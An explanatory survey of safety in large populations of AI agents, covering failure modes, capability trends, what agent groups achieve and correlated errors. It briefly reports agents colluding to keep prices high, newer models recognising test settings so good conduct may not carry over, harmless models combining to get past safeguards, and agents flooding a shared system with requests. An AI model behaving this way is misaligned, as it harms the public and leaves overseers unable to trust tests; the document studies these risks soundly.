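# Safety of Very Capable AI Agent Populations: What Changes as Agents Improve

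## Populations of AI agents and what grows with capability

Multi-agent safety research studies the harms that can arise when many AI systems act in the same world. An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps without a person approving each one. For example, a coding agent reads a bug report, edits files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. The agent's *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Developers can run many copies of one trained model at once. Each running copy is an *instance*, with its own context and task. Instances of the same model tend to behave alike because they have the same training, but they have no information about each other's work unless something connects them.

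An *agent population* is a set of many agents that share an environment and affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them as a group. Populations form easily because software is cheap to copy. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer can spread the huge cost of training over millions of instances. They also observe that developers build and test each system in isolation, although the systems will soon interact.

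How a population of agents forms affects who can step in when something goes wrong. In a team, one operator starts all the agents, gives them a common goal, and can read their messages or shut them down. Agents that work for different principals may meet in a market or a shared codebase, where each principal controls one agent and sees little of the others, and often nobody is responsible for the whole population. Agents can also meet by accident when an operator means to keep them apart but they find one another through something they can all reach, such as a shared file store. Nobody has written rules for that contact, and probably nobody is watching for it.

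### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' goals agree. That gives three failure modes:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. Two self-driving cars both need to avoid a crash, and swerve into each other.
- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate. An assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, and other people's assistants find nothing free.
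- Collusion: agents cooperate in a way that harms their principals or third parties. Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations appear to have learned to keep prices high at drivers' expense.

"Conflict" is used here in a broad technical sense to mean any outcome, among agents whose goals partly overlap, where a different outcome would make at least one agent better off and none worse off. This includes overfishing a lake until no fish are left, as well as war.

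Researchers demonstrated miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. They fine-tuned one copy (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian conventions, under which they pull to the left. The fine-tuned pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. The researchers deliberately created the conflict and gave the agents no chance to agree on a side beforehand, so the result doesn't show how common such conflicts are, but it does show that two agents can fail together while each follows a sensible rule.

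Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. Agents with identical goals have no reason to lie to each other, so one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow. The exceptions are when there is no time to talk or when no agent notices a need to coordinate. Conflict and collusion come from the agents' incentives, and more skill at pursuing a goal may make the outcome worse. In bargaining, each side gains by hiding how much it would accept, so even two excellent negotiators can fail to reach a deal. Hammond and colleagues concede that AI could also settle conflicts by searching through more possible compromises, monitoring agreements or mediating. These arguments come from game theory, and experiments have to test them one mechanism at a time.

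Their seven risk factors make any of these failures more likely. Several of the examples below are simple illustrations, and the rest come from cases Hammond and colleagues discuss.

| Risk factor | How it does harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent has relevant knowledge that another lacks | A buyer's agent cannot check a used car's condition and turns down a sound one |
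| Network effects | A small change in some agents or links changes the whole group | A false claim spreads as each agent passes it to the next |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours bad behaviour | Firms drop the negotiating agents that concede and keep the ones that bluff |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a loop | In 2011 two pricing bots on Amazon pushed a biology textbook to $24 million |
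| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make threats they cannot take back | An automated deterrent retaliates after a false alarm and nobody can call it off |
| Emergent agency | A combination of harmless parts has new abilities or goals | Several models, each safe alone, together complete a task that safeguards should block |
| Multi-agent security | Links between agents open new routes for attack | An attack on one agent spreads to the agents it talks to |

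The categories overlap. For example, private information might start a conflict, a feedback loop might escalate it, and a lack of trust might keep it going. According to the patchwork AGI hypothesis, a much more ambitious version of emergent agency, general intelligence will first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than in any single system.

### Why safe members do not guarantee a safe group

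*Alignment* is the degree to which an agent's aims and conduct match what its developers and principals intend. The prisoner's dilemma, a standard two-player game, shows why a population of well-aligned agents can still be unsafe.

Suppose two companies each send an agent to collect records from the same public database before a deadline. Each agent can restrain itself to a modest rate of requests or rush and send as many as possible. If both rush, the database becomes very slow. The numbers give the value of each outcome to the two principals, with agent A's principal first.

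| | B restrains | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A rushes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A's principal gets 5 from rushing instead of 3, and if B rushes, it gets 1 instead of 0. Rushing is therefore better for A's principal whatever B does, and the same reasoning holds for B. Both agents rush, and each principal gets 1 when each could have had 3 if both agents had restrained. Each agent does what its own principal would want given the other's move, without malice, incompetence or disloyalty, and safety testing either one alone would reveal no problem.

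Greater skill doesn't change the payoffs in the table, but it might help agents find one of several ways out. The owner of the database could impose a limit on both agents, if there is an owner with that authority. Repetition can also help, though not for agents that meet only once. Suppose the agents keep meeting, and each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction *d* of the same payoff now. Each shows restraint until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. Steady restraint is then worth 3/(1 − *d*), while breaking the arrangement is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so restraint is at least as good whenever *d* is 1/2 or more.

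An agent facing a near-copy of itself might also choose restraint, reasoning that the copy will probably choose as it does. If the two choices match with probability *p*, an agent can expect 3*p* from restraint and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) from rushing, so restraint has the higher expected payoff when *p* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality, and philosophers who defend it call the underlying theory evidential decision theory. The standard objection is that A's choice has no effect on B's, so A gets more by rushing whatever B does. The dispute has some practical importance for AI because two instances of one model with similar instructions may well match more than 71% of the time.

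The same payoffs can describe agents that set prices for rival sellers, where "restrain" means keeping prices high. In that case customers pay for the 3 that each seller earns, so the public is better off when the agents undercut each other. A general disposition to cooperate with other agents would therefore help with the database but harm customers in the market.

### What rises with capability

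People call a model "more capable" when several different quantities have gone up, usually together. They feed different problems.

- Skill is how often an agent succeeds at a task of a given difficulty.
- Length of task is how long a piece of connected work the agent can carry through.
- The number of copies depends on computing budgets more than on the model. Copies multiply rare events: if an agent does something harmful in one run out of 10,000, and runs are independent, then 10,000 runs bring a 63% chance of at least one such case.
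- Speed affects how much can happen before a person notices. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page on which that nonprofit evaluator publishes its measurements.
- Similarity rises when many agents derive from a few underlying models. It may help agents predict one another, and it also means they can make the same mistake at the same time.
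- Access to tools and money is something people grant, and they tend to grant more of it as agents prove useful. It largely sets how much damage a failure can do.

Some of these are much easier to control than others. An operator can cap the number of copies or set a spending limit within hours, without retraining anything.

Skill and length of task have the most systematic measurements. METR gives agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done, and records how long the people took. It then fits a curve to each agent's results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

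1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is exactly one half, and *h* is the agent's *50% time horizon*. It expresses the difficulty of the work in human hours. It is not the length of time an agent can run unattended, a common misreading that METR corrects. Nor do more copies lengthen it. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since anyone could split them among parallel workers.

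In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report, found that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days). In January, METR (2026) had estimated 196 days from models going back to 2019, and about 131 days from those since 2023.

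The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran an earlier METR analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizon estimates wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

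These tasks also differ from ordinary work. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. A more important limitation for the study of populations is that the tasks behind the time horizon are largely self-contained jobs for one agent. A 27-hour horizon is therefore weak evidence about how well an agent bargains, keeps a promise or notices that a colleague has gone wrong.

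### How to tell whether a problem grows

A problem can grow because each interaction becomes more likely to fail, or because total harm rises as there are more interactions with more at stake. Total expected harm is roughly the number of interactions, times the chance that one fails, times the damage when it does. If better models halve the chance of failure while companies run ten times as many interactions, and the damage per failure stays the same, expected harm rises fivefold even though laboratory tests show an improvement.

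To study how capability affects the chance of failure, researchers usually compare model generations. They put agents built on an older model into a scenario, repeat it with a newer model, and count the failures. But the newer model differs in much more than capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. Developers also use that later stage to teach a model how to behave, including what to refuse and whom to obey. A fall in failures between two generations may therefore come from greater skill, better safety training, or both. The ambulance experiment, in which the models shared a base, gives some idea of how large the effect of training can be, since narrow fine-tuning raised the failure rate from 5% to 77.5%.

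Bengio and colleagues report that newer models also distinguish test settings from real deployment more often than earlier models did. Agents might therefore behave well in a simulated market because they recognise the simulation, in which case their good conduct would not carry over to a real one.

Some comparisons are better controlled. Researchers can keep the model fixed and give it more computing time to think, which raises skill without retraining, though only over a limited range. They can test the same model before and after safety training. They can also keep the model fixed and vary the number of copies, the mix of models or the permissions, which isolates the effects of those changes fairly cleanly. In theoretical work, they can ask whether a failure would persist if every agent were perfectly skilled. The ambulance failure would disappear if such agents had a moment to communicate,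 but the failure in the one-round prisoner's dilemma would remain. Incidents such as the one in July 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face provide evidence from outside simulations, but a single incident has no comparison group.

Even a clean comparison needs a scale for capability, and the time horizon is an uneven one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily with task length outside that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the rate of some failure is plotted against time horizon, it could appear to speed up or level off merely because of where the models'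 horizons fall on the scale. The choice of scale doesn't affect whether the failure became more or less common between two models.

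## What groups of agents can do that single agents cannot

METR's time horizon describes one agent working alone. A group can do more because its members can try many approaches at once, specialise, share tools and records, and carry on a project after any one instance has stopped. How much more depends on the task, and researchers disagree about how much of the gain comes from agents working together rather than from the extra computing used to run many agents.

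### Parallel search

Suppose each agent solves a problem with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of *n* agents succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, this probability is about 10% for 10 agents, 63% for 100, and more than 99% for 500. The same arithmetic makes rare accidents likely across many runs.

The formula assumes that something can pick out the one success from the 99 failures. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests, so mathematics and software suit parallel search. A hundred business plans containing one good one are much less useful, because somebody has to read them all. The attempts must also differ, because if every copy of a model makes the same attempt, 100 agents succeed 1% of the time, the same as one agent.

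Many tasks are chains in which each step uses the previous step's result. If ten agents each do one step and get it right 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 35% of the time (0.9^10). Three independent tries at each step would raise that to 99%, but only if someone can tell a good result from a bad one before the next step begins. Dependence between steps also limits speed. If a fifth of the work must be done in sequence, 100 agents can finish at most 4.8 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can finish more than five times as fast.

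*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an example of this limit. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. While the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the core of the Linux operating system was a single huge task, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Sixteen agents were no better than one until Carlini split the task by compiling most of the files, chosen at random, with an existing compiler and the rest with the new one, so that different agents hit different bugs.

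### Specialisation and lasting records

Carlini also gave some agents special roles. One merged duplicate code, another worked on the compiler's speed, and another kept the documentation up to date. The agents had no coordinator and couldn't message each other. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file in a shared folder. Each new instance started with no memory of earlier work, so it read the progress notes left by earlier ones. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. It produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux with some help from an existing compiler.

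Each agent's ability still mattered a great deal. Carlini had given earlier models the same task, and the compiler built by the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, could not compile any large real project. Even the 16 agents, which ran on Opus 4.6, reached a point where new features kept breaking old ones.

With a better store of records, agents can work in parallel even on tasks that depend on each other. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes an 11-day project in which Claude agents wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem. Their platform stored each intermediate statement as a node in a shared graph and attached a proof once one was accepted. An agent could therefore build on a statement while another was still trying to prove it. This works only if the statement is true, so other agents usually checked it before anyone started on the proof, and they caught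 several false statements early. The finished proof depends on 29,511 theorems. People sometimes commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line goal.

Human organisations also divide work and keep files, but agents can share those files more completely. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) points out that agents exploring in parallel with a common long-term memory have no exact human equivalent.

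### Searching for flaws and building a game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compared a group of agents that communicated with agents that worked separately. The communicating group had 45 agents, all instructed to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and all of them could use a shared forum and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. The agents that worked separately each searched a part of the code that the researchers had assigned.

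With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The group used 27 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents, so it found about three times as many flaws per token. But roughly half of the group's flaws were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Within those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

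So the group's advantage came largely from choosing where to search. Its agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and the two methods found only 12 flaws in common. The experiment didn't test agents that could search anywhere but couldn't communicate, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the forum and how much from the freedom to search anywhere. The choice of model also made a large difference. A group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

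Finding flaws is an easy case for a group because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil anyone else's work. In a harder experiment, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared codebase. The researchers measured the fraction of the agents' proposed changes that were merged into the main version of the code. They also measured code sharing, which is how much of the files an agent worked on had been written by others.

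| Model | Proposed changes merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few, and fewer as the group grew | Some, but changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Very little; agents kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

The 80-agent Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 groups opened 876 and 980 proposed changes, respectively, and left most of them unresolved. Telling the agents which teams to form or appointing one as chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, even those from groups that coordinated well, so a high merge rate does not guarantee a good product.

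The results suggest that coordination doesn't simply follow from general ability. Sonnet models are smaller than Opus or Mythos models, yet Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents both shared code and merged most of it. It was also the newest, so its training may explain the result better than its general ability does.

### When adding agents helps

A group of agents usually uses more compute than a single agent, which makes many published comparisons of the two unfair. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies of agent teams. The team beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with several separate answers from one model, usually combined by majority vote.

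In one set of results from the audit, averaged over 14 pairings of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. Taking a vote on the answers the five agents gave before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. The debate therefore took more computation than the vote and gave less accurate answers.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a simple model of how discussion can raise or lower a group's accuracy. In each round, let *a* be the chance that an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one, and *b* the chance that an agent with a right answer switches to a wrong one. If a fraction *p* of agents start out right, that fraction changes by (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*, so accuracy falls whenever *p* is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* at 20% and *b* at 10%, this threshold is about 67%, so a group that starts at 50% accuracy improves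 with discussion, while one that starts at 80% gets worse. If *a* and *b* stay the same, better models would therefore benefit less from discussion. But *b* may be lower for better models, since they may be harder to talk out of a correct answer.

In a larger controlled comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on six kinds of task, alone and in four team designs, for 260 combinations. Teams and single agents had the same total budget of working steps, so each team member had fewer steps than a single agent. The table gives the average success of single agents and the relative change for two of the team designs.

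| Task | Single agent | Agents working apart | Agents under a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Averaged over all tasks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied widely. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. By contrast, crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object, while a team assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check an inventory that every agent could already see.

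In that design, the system joined the outputs of agents working apart without a vote or a check to select the best, so one success among several failures brought little benefit. The agents' poor results therefore need not contradict the formula for parallel search.

Kim and colleagues also concluded that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Some decline in benefit is plausible, since a strong agent leaves less to improve, but the 45% threshold is weakly supported. It is the ratio of two coefficients in a statistical model, and the coefficient for the direct effect of adding agents is not distinguishable from zero. The table also has exceptions. On command-line tasks, single agents succeeded well below 45% of the time, yet adding a coordinator still made results worse. The teams had at most four agents, all running on models from 2025 or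 earlier.

Other work supports the general pattern. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that teams' advantage shrank as the underlying models improved, because newer models can keep track of long tasks by themselves. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens, and a single agent matched or beat teams at questions that require linking several facts. Their explanation is that a message between agents can't contain more information than its sender had, and usually contains less. They expect teams to catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long context, or when the team can use more tokens.

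Agents gain more from communicating when they start with different information. Anthropic tested this by dividing facts among four agents so that the facts they all held pointed to the wrong choice. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups on other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. In this case, greater capability made groups better at pooling what their members knew, but even the best group did worse than a single agent with all the facts, which was nearly always right.

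Communication overhead also grows with group size. A group of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 28 for 8 agents and 496 for 32. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had groups of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Token use per agent fell as groups grew to about 8 agents and then rose, while total token use kept rising. These measurements don't show whether the larger groups built better software.

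Most of these studies test whether a team is a good way to spend a fixed budget, which matters to a company choosing a product. For safety, it matters more what a group can achieve with whatever budget its operator is willing to pay for, and that budget can be very large.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI used a group of agents to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

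OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the successful group had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. They reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 more hours to produce a computer-checked version. Work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens, which one instance writing 100 tokens a second would need about 41 years to produce. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

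The 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages, or roughly 270 each. They form about 50 million pairs, so most pairs can't have exchanged a direct message. The group probably worked more as many parallel clusters than as one large conversation.

OpenAI's researchers made several decisions that shaped the search. They assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, with some trying to prove that flows stay smooth and others that they can break down. They also gave the agents some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took roughly 50 hours to solve one of these, which concerned a related set of equations for fluids without viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems and gave them that solution as a starting point. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. They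 also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

It is therefore hard to say how much of the achievement came from using a group. The model was new and, by OpenAI's account, significantly more capable than its best public model at the time. Nobody tried the problem with 10,000 agents that couldn't communicate, or with 100 agents and more time, for comparison. But the case does show that a developer with enough money can produce decades of one instance's output in less than four days, and that this can achieve something nobody had managed in about 90 years.

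### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. The paper's "patchwork AGI hypothesis" suggests that a network of agents may reach this level before any single agent does. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) anticipated this idea by describing general intelligence as a collection of AI services.

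AI skills are uneven. A model may reason at doctoral level on one problem and fail at an easier one, and agents also differ in their tools and in the software built around them. An agent that can delegate doesn't need every skill itself. To write a financial report, it could have one agent search for news, another extract figures from company filings and a third analyse the trends.

Such networks are expected to become common because using the most powerful model for every small job wastes money. Businesses buy cheaper specialists instead, and then need a way to send each task to the right one. Standard protocols for communication between agents make this easier. If connecting agents becomes cheap enough, the network could grow dense without anyone deciding to build an AGI. Tomašev and colleagues think the last step to AGI could be gradual, or could come suddenly when someone introduces a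 much better orchestrator, the agent that divides up work and assigns it.

The most serious objection is that a single strong model may become general before a group of specialists does. Each new generation of models fills gaps that specialists used to fill, a trend Gao and colleagues measured. Part of the original case is also already out of date. In 2025 Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models had time horizons below 3 hours on software tasks, but METR's November 2026 figure is 27 hours. The economic argument shows that cheap specialists will probably exist, but not that their combined skills will become general first.

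A defender can reply that a network may also include the strongest model. If the orchestrator can identify when that model should do the whole job, the network should be at least as capable as its best member. This is a good reason to expect groups to stay ahead of individuals, but it doesn't support the claim about which comes first, because a network that sends every hard task to one general model is hardly a patchwork. *Position* (2026), which argues for agent systems as a path to AGI, acknowledges that there is no theoretical proof that they are better overall.

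The most impressive groups so far also differ from the hypothesis. The compiler, the Fermat proof and the Navier–Stokes result mostly came from many instances of one general model. This is closer to what the essay *AGIs as collectives* describes, where the members start out nearly identical and each is generally intelligent. The difference affects safety because removing one essential member might disable a patchwork of specialists, but in a group of interchangeable generalists another copy can take over the missing job.

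Tomašev and colleagues would still count a patchwork of agents that hired humans for narrow tasks as AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and did the coordinating. The Navier–Stokes group falls short of that standard even within mathematics, since people chose its problem and redirected its work.

### What a test of one agent can miss

Developers often test a model for dangerous abilities by giving a single agent a task. Suppose the agent's true success rate is one in 1,000 and the developer runs 100 attempts. There is a 90% chance that every attempt fails, which would make the model look incapable. Yet 10,000 independent agents with the same success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once.

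A developer can partly correct for this without running a large group by making more attempts, estimating the success rate and using the parallel search formula to estimate results at larger scale. The correction is most useful for tasks where a computer can recognise success, such as finding a working software flaw, because one success among thousands of failures is then easy to exploit.

No such formula covers specialisation, shared tools or work that builds up over weeks, so testers have to run groups of agents to measure their effects. Tomašev and colleagues recommend adversarially testing whole collectives and tracking the hardest tasks that the most capable combinations of agents can complete. However, tests of small groups may not show how large ones behave. In Anthropic's game experiment, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged a much smaller share of their changes with 80 agents than with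 10, so a test of 10 would have overstated how well the larger groups coordinated. Few outside testers could afford to repeat a run that costs millions of dollars.

The results can also go out of date while the model stays the same, because a better orchestrator or a better way of storing shared results can make a group more capable. For example, 16 agents were all stuck on the same bug until Carlini found a way to split up the Linux task, which let them make progress again with the same model.

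## Shared errors among similar agents

The parallel search formula assumes that agents fail independently, but Carlini's 16 agents all hit the same Linux bug. In a *correlated failure*, many agents make the same mistake at once because they are alike. This wastes effort in a search, but it does more harm when people rely on agents to outvote or catch one another's mistakes.

### Why agents make the same choices

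Two instances of one model have identical weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its responses. If they also have the same instructions and tools, they differ only in what each has read so far and in the randomness in how each picks its words.

Anthropic's August 2026 study of agent groups found that agents can make very similar choices. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of the 30 agents, which all started at the same moment, named their branch (a separate working version of the code) "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When agents could build anything impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into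 similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

When similar agents choose the same branch name, the result is only a nuisance, but in a repeated prisoner's dilemma their similarity sharply reduced their rewards. Although they could communicate, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time (the equivalent of rushing the database). They did this even though an agent that expects its copies to choose as it does has a reason to cooperate.

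Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and don't all run on Claude. But models from different developers also make similar mistakes, probably in part because they are trained on much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company made the same errors more often, but this explained only a small part of the agreement.

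Shared errors can also be biased in one direction. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on the features of 300 writing systems. The models tended to attribute the same features to too many scripts, with an average correlation of 0.91 between models. A quirk in one company's training would not produce the same bias in all four.

Some shared errors come from the task itself. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with five coding systems, 23 models and three programming languages. They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million random inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but this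 happened on 429. Many programs contained the same geometric mistake. To find the smallest circle enclosing three points, they calculated the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

### How many independent judgements a group is worth

Suppose *N* agents estimate the same quantity. Their errors each have variance σ² (a measure of spread), and any two agents' errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that move together exactly. The average of their estimates has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*. The average of *M* independent agents would have a variance of σ²/*M*. The two are equal when

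*M* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

*M* is the effective number of independent judgements. For *N* = 1,000 agents with a correlation of ρ = 0.1, it is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. As *N* grows, *M* approaches 1/ρ, so *M* is also about 10 for a million such agents.

| Correlation | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
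| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The formula can make a group look safer than it is. For example, if every agent overestimates by the same amount, that bias doesn't change ρ. An average correlation can also hide rare cases in which every agent fails. Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that for three or more models, pairwise correlations can't determine how often all of them are wrong together.

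For example, suppose 1% of questions contain a trap that catches every one of 1,000 agents, and the agents err independently on 10% of the rest. The correlation between two agents' errors is only about 0.08, so the formula gives the group an effective size of about 12 independent agents. Twelve independent agents with the same error rate would all be wrong on about three questions in a trillion, but these 1,000 agents are all wrong on 1% of questions.

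Chen looked for such joint failures in 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 failed on the same 17 (5.2%), compared with an estimate of 2.3% based on pairwise correlations. With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Chen also gave a group of models 79 science questions, first with multiple-choice options and then without. With the options, at least one model answered each question correctly, but without them all the models failed on the same 10 questions. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often all models fail together, because some model can usually guess the right option.

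### Votes

Under the Condorcet jury theorem (1785), if independent voters choose between two options and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how far this carries over to AI models. Nine models from seven developers judged whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither.

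The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the group worth about 2.2 independent voters. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Independent voters with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

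Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some answers scored as errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent voters. Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to four to six on the same kinds of material, so human judgements also overlap, though less.

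Correlated votes can still be useful, because a majority vote removes mistakes that only one member makes, though not those that most members share. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 AI judges to check product data for online shops. By the same formula they were worth only 2.6 votes, yet the panel did better than any of its members. When Ron and colleagues combined their programs in threes and took the majority output, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst trio on 419.

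### Markets and scarce resources

A market can absorb mistakes that offset one another. Suppose 1,000 trading agents each buy or sell one share with equal probability. If they decide independently, the typical gap between buying and selling is about 32 shares (the square root of 1,000). If each pair of decisions has a correlation of 0.1, the gap rises tenfold, to about 318 shares. This calculation is an illustration and not evidence about real markets, where agents also differ in their goals and information.

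Some evidence suggests that AI forecasts, which traders might use, are closely correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, though on different questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

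Anthropic observed similar crowding when agents competed for a scarce resource. The agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. Frequent requests may help one agent if few others make them, but they stop helping once every agent does the same.

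*Algorithmic monoculture* is the term economists and computer scientists use for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. It comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical crops. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a monoculture can make collective decisions worse even when nothing unexpected happens.

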